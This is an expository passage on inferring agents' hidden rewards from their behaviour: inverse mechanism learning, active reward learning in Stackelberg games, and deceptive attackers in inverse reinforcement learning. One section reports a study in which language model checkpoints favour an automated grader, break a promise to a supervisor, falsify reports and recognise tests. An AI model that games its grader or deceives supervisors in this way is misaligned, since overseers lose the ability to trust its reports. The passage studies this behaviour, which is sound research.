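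$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\gamma^t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the agent's policy, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A large reward makes the agent noticeably more likely to repeat the action, and a reward of zero changes nothing. If the agent learns at all, its reward therefore cannot be zero everywhere.

The observer can't see $\theta$, so Sivakumar and colleagues estimate the policy at different times from bundles of successive trajectories, and infer the rewards from how that estimate changes. A larger bundle gives a less noisy estimate but mixes behaviour from before and after the agent learned something. They assume the learning rate is small and known, and that the observer sees every state and action. If the observer assumed half the true learning rate, the inferred rewards would be twice the real ones.

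### Recovering a hidden payoff rule

In the auction studies, the observer knew the rules and inferred the players' values. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, consider the case where the rules are secret. For example, a delivery platform might pay bonuses by an undisclosed formula that depends on what all its workers do. The observer sees the workers' choices over time but not their pay, and wants to recover the formula.

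An and Du assume that each player keeps a score for every action. After each round, the scores move towards what each action would have earned, given what the others did:

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \alpha\, u_i(\cdot, a_{-i}(t)).$$

The player then chooses by a softmax over these scores, with an occasional random action. The method, differentiable inverse mechanism learning, represents the unknown payoff rule $u$ as a neural network and fits it as follows:

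1. For each round, use the current guess at the rule to compute what every player would have earned from every action, with the other players' actual choices held fixed.
2. Update the scores and predict each player's next choice.
3. Adjust the rule so that the choices the players really made become more probable.

Every step is differentiable, so the program can trace a wrong prediction back through the players' learning to the payoff rule.

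Alice and Bob show why learning can reveal more than settled play. When both toss coins each morning, Alice's behaviour looks the same whether or not sharing a road adds ten minutes to the trip. Now suppose she is still learning and reacts only to the previous day ($\alpha = 1$), with a temperature of five minutes. After a day when Bob took the bridge, the tunnel looks ten minutes faster, and she takes it with probability 88%. After a day when he took the tunnel, she takes it with probability 12%. The observer can now infer that the tunnel looks ten minutes faster in the first case and ten minutes slower in the second, and so detect the congestion.

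The same is true of larger games. Two settled softmax-rational players with six actions each gave ten equations for 60 payoff differences. If each player responds separately to each of the other's six actions, there are 60 equations, enough to determine all the differences. This only works if the players try enough combinations of actions, as An and Du acknowledge. If Bob had always taken the bridge, we could have learned nothing about a shared tunnel from watching Alice learn.

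An and Du prove that, however much the players explore, their choices reveal only how a player's payoff differs between her own actions when the others' choices are held fixed. If Alice received a £100 bonus whenever Bob took the bridge, whichever road she took herself, her behaviour would not change. An auditor could therefore find out how the platform's formula steers its workers, but not how much it pays them.

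An and Du tested the method on simulated players. With four players, five actions each and a randomly generated payoff rule, it recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every combination of actions. In two games with a simple economic structure, a model that already had the right formula did best, with almost no error, and the neural network came reasonably close. In games where only the number of players choosing each action mattered, the method recovered payoff differences accurately with up to 300 players, but its predictions of how the whole group would behave under different learning settings got worse as the group grew.

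When An and Du gave the method the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong temperature, these predictions were poor in every small game. In the commuting example, an observer who believed that Alice's temperature was ten minutes instead of five would conclude that sharing a road delays her by twenty minutes instead of ten. An and Du changed only the settings, not the type of learning, and their players know what every action would have earned, even the ones they didn't take. A delivery worker normally sees only her own pay, and Nisan and Noti's players went on overbidding after hundreds of auctions, so for real people the assumed learning rule may be wrong in much more than its temperature.

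## Why watching may not be enough

An observer who only watches has to wait for the players to create an informative situation, such as a day when Bob joins Alice in the tunnel. An observer who takes part in the game can also change her own behaviour and see how the others respond.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) work out when this is necessary and how to do it efficiently in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They use Stackelberg games, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. For example, rangers who set a patrol schedule are leaders, and poachers who adapt to it are followers. The leader can also commit to a random mixture, such as patrolling the river on a fifth of nights. The follower then knows the mixture but not what the leader will do on a particular night.

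### Judging a reward by the decisions it leads to

The leader knows its own payoffs and wants to infer the follower's. Bergerault and colleagues don't require the inferred reward to be correct. They ask how much the leader loses by relying on it. Let $J(\mu)$ be the leader's average payoff from strategy $\mu$ once the follower has responded, and let $\hat\mu$ be the strategy that looks best under the inferred reward. The loss, which they call Stackelberg sub-optimality, is

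$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\mu) = \max_{\mu} J(\mu) - J(\hat\mu).$$

Regret compares strategies while holding the other player's behaviour fixed, but here the follower reacts to every change of strategy. The follower's reward is strategically identifiable if the data determine it well enough to make this loss as small as we like.

Suppose a city is the leader and Alice is the follower. The city either keeps the tunnel free ($a_1$) or charges a toll ($a_2$), and Alice takes the tunnel ($b_1$) or the bridge ($b_2$). She is softmax-rational with temperature 1. The tunnel has always been free, and she has used it on 80% of days, so without a toll it is worth $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ more to her than the bridge.

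Watching her on toll-free days doesn't show what she would do if there were a toll, which would cost her money but also clear the traffic. With a toll, she would use the tunnel on 95% of days if it were worth 3 more to her than the bridge, and on 5% if it were worth 3 less. The city earns 1 when she pays the toll, 0 when she avoids it, and a safe 0.5 from a government grant when the tunnel is free. Charging the toll every day would earn the city an average of 0.95 a day in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The city cannot know whether charging would earn more than the grant, however many toll-free days it observes.

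A single day with a toll would help a great deal in telling the two cases apart. If they were equally likely beforehand and Alice took the tunnel that day, the odds in favour of the first would rise to $e^3$, or about 20 to 1.

The same problem would have arisen if the city had used a mixed strategy, such as always charging the toll on a random half of days. Alice would then have responded to the average of her two payoff differences. The city would know that average but neither difference, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns (the rank condition fails).

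Some gaps in the city's knowledge are harmless. If the toll could never earn the city more than 0.4 a day, the city would keep the tunnel free whatever Alice wanted. Her payoffs under a toll would still be unidentified, but the city wouldn't need to know them to make its decision.

### What a single strategy cannot guarantee

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, for any fixed leader strategy, there are two followers who respond identically but require different decisions from the leader. Suppose the leader plays $a_1$ half the time and $a_2$ the other half, and wants the follower to choose $b_1$. One follower values $b_1$ 0.5 more than $b_2$ when the leader plays $a_1$, and 0.5 less when the leader plays $a_2$. The other has the opposite preferences. Both are indifferent against this strategy and choose at random, so their recorded choices look the same.

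If the temperature is 1, always playing $a_1$ makes the first follower choose $b_1$ 62% of the time but the second only 38%, and always playing $a_2$ does the reverse. A leader who keeps to the even mixture sees either follower choose $b_1$ 50% of the time, 12 percentage points less than the best possible result. In general, no method that observes responses to only one strategy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be below a positive constant, which is about 0.08 when leader payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1.

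This is a worst-case result. The proof fixes the leader's strategy first and then chooses the pair of followers, so it doesn't show that every game has this problem. In many games, a fixed strategy gives enough independent equations to determine the follower's reward.

### How fast any method can learn

Changing strategies removes this barrier, but the leader still learns at a limited rate. Bergerault and colleagues prove a lower bound for a game in which the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Whatever method the leader uses, there is a follower for whom its expected loss after $K$ interactions is at least

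$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest payoff in absolute value. The bound requires at least 32 features and four interactions per feature. Halving it takes four times as many interactions.

The proof uses a leader with $d$ actions, only one of which affects the follower, and only slightly. With 32 actions and 3,200 interactions, that action raises the probability of the response the leader wants from 50% to about 51.2%. Finding it is like looking for one slightly biased coin among 32. The construction makes the effect smaller as the number of interactions $K$ grows, so it is always hard to detect with the available data.

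### Choosing informative strategies

To learn at about this rate, Bergerault and colleagues choose the strategies whose responses should tell the leader most about what it doesn't yet know. They assume that the follower is softmax-rational with a known temperature $\lambda$. If $\psi_\mu(b)$ is the average feature list that the follower gets from action $b$ under strategy $\mu$, the information in one response is

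$$I_\mu(\theta) = \frac{1}{\lambda^2} \operatorname{Cov}_{b \sim \nu_\mu}\left[\psi_\mu(b)\right],$$

where $\theta$ contains the reward weights and $\nu_\mu$ is the follower's response to $\mu$. This matrix, called the Fisher information, is large when the follower's options have different features and the follower is undecided between them. The algorithm has a warm-up phase and then a loop:

1. Before the game starts, compute a mix of leader actions that covers every aspect of the reward that responses can reveal. Play these actions for a set number of rounds.
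2. Find the weights $\hat\theta$ that make all the responses so far most probable.
3. Add up the information already collected, $G = \rho I + \sum_\tau I_{\mu_\tau}(\hat\theta)$, where $\rho$ is a small constant and $I$ the identity matrix.
4. Commit to the strategy with the highest score $\operatorname{tr}\left(G^{-1} I_\mu(\hat\theta)\right)$. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ gives more weight to whatever the leader knows least about.
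5. Observe the follower's response and return to step 2. After $K$ rounds of this loop, use the final weights to choose a strategy.

For example, suppose the city has observed Alice on 100 toll-free days, $\rho$ is 1, and the initial guess is that a toll would leave her indifferent. Each toll-free day gave $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ units of information about her first payoff difference, so another toll-free day scores $0.16/17 \approx 0.01$. A day with a toll scores 0.25, so the algorithm charges a toll.

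With high probability, the leader's loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound's dependence on $K$, but the lower bound grows only with $\sqrt{d}$. Bergerault and colleagues also state a bound of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ for the average loss, which would match the lower bound in both $d$ and $K$. They say this follows from the first bound by a standard argument, but averaging the first bound seems to leave the factor $d$ in place.

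The guarantee also requires a long warm-up, whose length grows with $e^{2S/\lambda}$, where $S$ is the largest possible size of the reward weights and $\lambda$ is the temperature. This factor is about 400 if $S$ is three times the temperature and about 160,000 if it is six times. When one option is much better than the others, the follower hardly ever picks anything else, so each response reveals little about the rewards.

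However, some randomness in the follower's choices is useful. If Alice always took the better road, the city could vary how often it charged the toll and find the point at which she switched. That would give the ratio of her two payoff differences but not the size of either. An earlier study of active learning, *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), calls this advantage "the blessing of bounded rationality". *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) also lets the leader choose its actions to learn about a softmax-rational follower, but according to Bergerault and colleagues, its analysis covers only the limit as the number of observations goes to infinity.

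Bergerault and colleagues leave games with several steps as an open problem. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) deals with such games by inferring a reward from the follower's best response to the leader's current policy. The inferred reward explains the follower's behaviour under that policy but, as the toll example shows, may not predict the response to a different policy.

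### Rangers and poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The park is a grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers choose among 23 patrol routes of ten steps each. A softmax-rational poacher, who knows how often they use each route, then picks a location. The poacher's reward has three features: how much of the location the patrol covers, how valuable the location is, and the product of the two. Under the true weights of 0, 1 and −2/3, full coverage takes away two thirds of a location's value.

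They compared the active algorithm with two simpler ones that also fit the most likely weights. One picked a new random patrol strategy every round, and the other picked one at the start and kept it. Three other methods learned from poachers' responses to rangers who were already playing an equilibrium strategy, which real rangers would not know in advance. One of these, adapted from Liao and colleagues, also used the rangers' actions and so had twice as many observations.

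Over 50 runs, the active algorithm roughly matched or beat the best of these methods. On the objective used in training, it was only slightly ahead of the strongest equilibrium-based method. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers' priorities changed and they had to plan new patrols from the same inferred reward. Bergerault and colleagues tested this on ten new objectives, chosen from 500 random ones to be as different from one another as possible. The warm-up made little difference between a version with 50 rounds of it and one with none, both far fewer than the theory requires.

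This experiment does not really test the impossibility result. A fixed patrol strategy gives 22 equations for only three unknown weights, with one equation for each location compared with a reference location. Watching a single strategy for long enough would therefore usually determine the reward, so actively choosing strategies mainly saves time.

A second, artificial game shows the difference better. The leader has many actions, but the follower's payoffs depend only on whether the leader plays the first one. That action would earn the leader 0.88 on average, while the others earn a guaranteed 0.75. A leader who initially believes the follower is indifferent would expect only 0.50 from the first action, so would never try it. The active algorithm tries it because no other action is informative. Random strategies do badly when there are many actions, because a mixture that plays the first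 action 5% of the time gives less than 1% as much information as playing it every time.

### Changing what an AI model believes

A leader tells two possible rewards apart by changing its own strategy. An experimenter can do something similar by changing what the agent believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model may try to do what its users or developers want, or it may try to get a high score from the grader, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the users or developers want.

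To separate the motives, they train two copies of the same model on fabricated documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In the documents for the first copy, the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and the developer's leadership prefers another. For the second copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how models behave. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is how much more often the first copy uses the style that its grader prefers:

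$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{first copy}) - P(f \mid \text{second copy}).$$

Here $f$ is the style, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones, that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents and the developer prefers in the second copy's.

Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because the model might infer that users want the same thing as the grader. In early tests with models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a particular party, this simpler method failed to identify that party. They could also have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

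Suppose a model follows softmax choice, gives weight $w_G$ to pleasing the grader and $w_D$ to pleasing the developer, and has its own preference $c$ for style $f$. The log-odds of using $f$ are $c + w_G - w_D$ in the first copy and $c - w_G + w_D$ in the second. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $c$ and leaves $2(w_G - w_D)$. The comparison therefore identifies only the difference between the two weights, so a third party could matter more than either the grader or the developer.

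The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, measuring three style choices across 14 coding evaluations. On average, the later checkpoints favoured the grader more over users, developers and a fictional EU law, while preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks but small or uncertain on others.

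They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Under the softmax model, the grader's weight exceeds leadership's by about 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 2.1 at the late one. A similar change appeared in a task where the trained model could falsify regulatory reports.

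Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known motives. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. A model trained to please users was harder to identify, since it appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which had leaned towards the grader beforehand. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, a safety organisation. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 for the other, up from 2.

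The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and training procedure many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no reward-seeking in a new model, they could not be sure whether the model lacked the motive or the method had failed. The method tests retrained copies of the model, so the conclusions apply to the original only if the documents changed the copies' beliefs and nothing else.

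### Agents with a reason to conceal their aims

Højmark and colleagues observed models that recognised tests described in the prompt and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. The active algorithm for Stackelberg games would also have trouble with such an agent, because it assumes that the follower responds to each strategy without considering anything else. A poacher who knew that the rangers were learning from him might avoid his favourite spot for a while.

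Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a zero-sum game over several steps. An attacker knows the true reward parameter $\theta$, but a defender knows only how likely each possible value is. Both see the state and each other's past actions, and neither sees any rewards during play. If $p(\theta)$ is the defender's current belief, it should change after action $a$ in state $s$ to

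$$p'(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(a \mid s, \theta')\, p(\theta')},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that an attacker with aim $\theta$ takes that action. The attacker's future earnings depend on $p'$, so the attacker has to weigh what an action earns now against what it gives away.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a thief makes two visits, each to a museum or a gallery, and a guard chooses at the same time which building to protect. This thief values the museum at 2/3 and the gallery at 1/3. He gets a building's full value if it is unguarded and half if it is guarded. The guard in the first row of the table relies on old records in which thieves preferred the gallery.

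| Guard's strategy | Thief visits the museum twice | Thief visits the gallery, then the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the gallery both times | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Toss a coin, then protect the building the thief chose first | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Toss a coin, then protect that building with probability 7/8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Zhang and colleagues compare the first two totals in the left-hand column to show the benefit of learning during the game. But the guard in the second row is too trusting, and the thief can exploit this to earn 0.92 by visiting the gallery first. The guard in the last row makes both plans equally profitable, so the thief gains nothing from this trick.

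If the guard initially thinks the thief is equally likely to prefer either building, the thief's best strategy is to toss a coin for the first visit and go to the building he prefers on the second. This lowers his expected earnings from the first visit by a quarter, but the guard learns nothing about his preference before the second. His expected total is 0.875, compared with 0.67 if the guard had known his preference from the start.

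Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent acts as if nobody will use its behaviour to learn about it. If an observer expects thieves to visit their favourite building first 90% of the time, then seeing this thief at the gallery would make the observer 90% sure that he prefers it. The correct probability is still 50%, because thieves with either preference toss the same coin. Watching the first visits of many such thieves would not help, because the visits would split evenly and the thieves would look indifferent. The second visit reveals the preference, but too late for the guard to use it.

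The updating formula is correct even for a deceptive attacker, but it requires the attacker's strategy for every possible aim, which the defender doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a second, "dual" game, in which the defender keeps a number for each possible aim instead of a probability. The defender can update these numbers using only the attacker's actions and the resulting states. The guard finds the 7/8 rule in a similar way, by comparing what the thief could earn from each plan, without deciding which kind of thief he is facing.

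Deception becomes less useful in longer games because the attacker eventually has to pursue the real aim. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably why, in simulated attacks on computer networks, defenders who learned during the attack held attackers to lower rewards than defenders who relied on past behaviour. However, the attackers' aims had generally changed since the earlier data, as in the museum example. Old records are useful when they are still accurate. If the thief had still preferred the gallery, the guard in the first row would have held him to 0.67. No guard who had to learn the thief's preference during the game could guarantee a figure that low.
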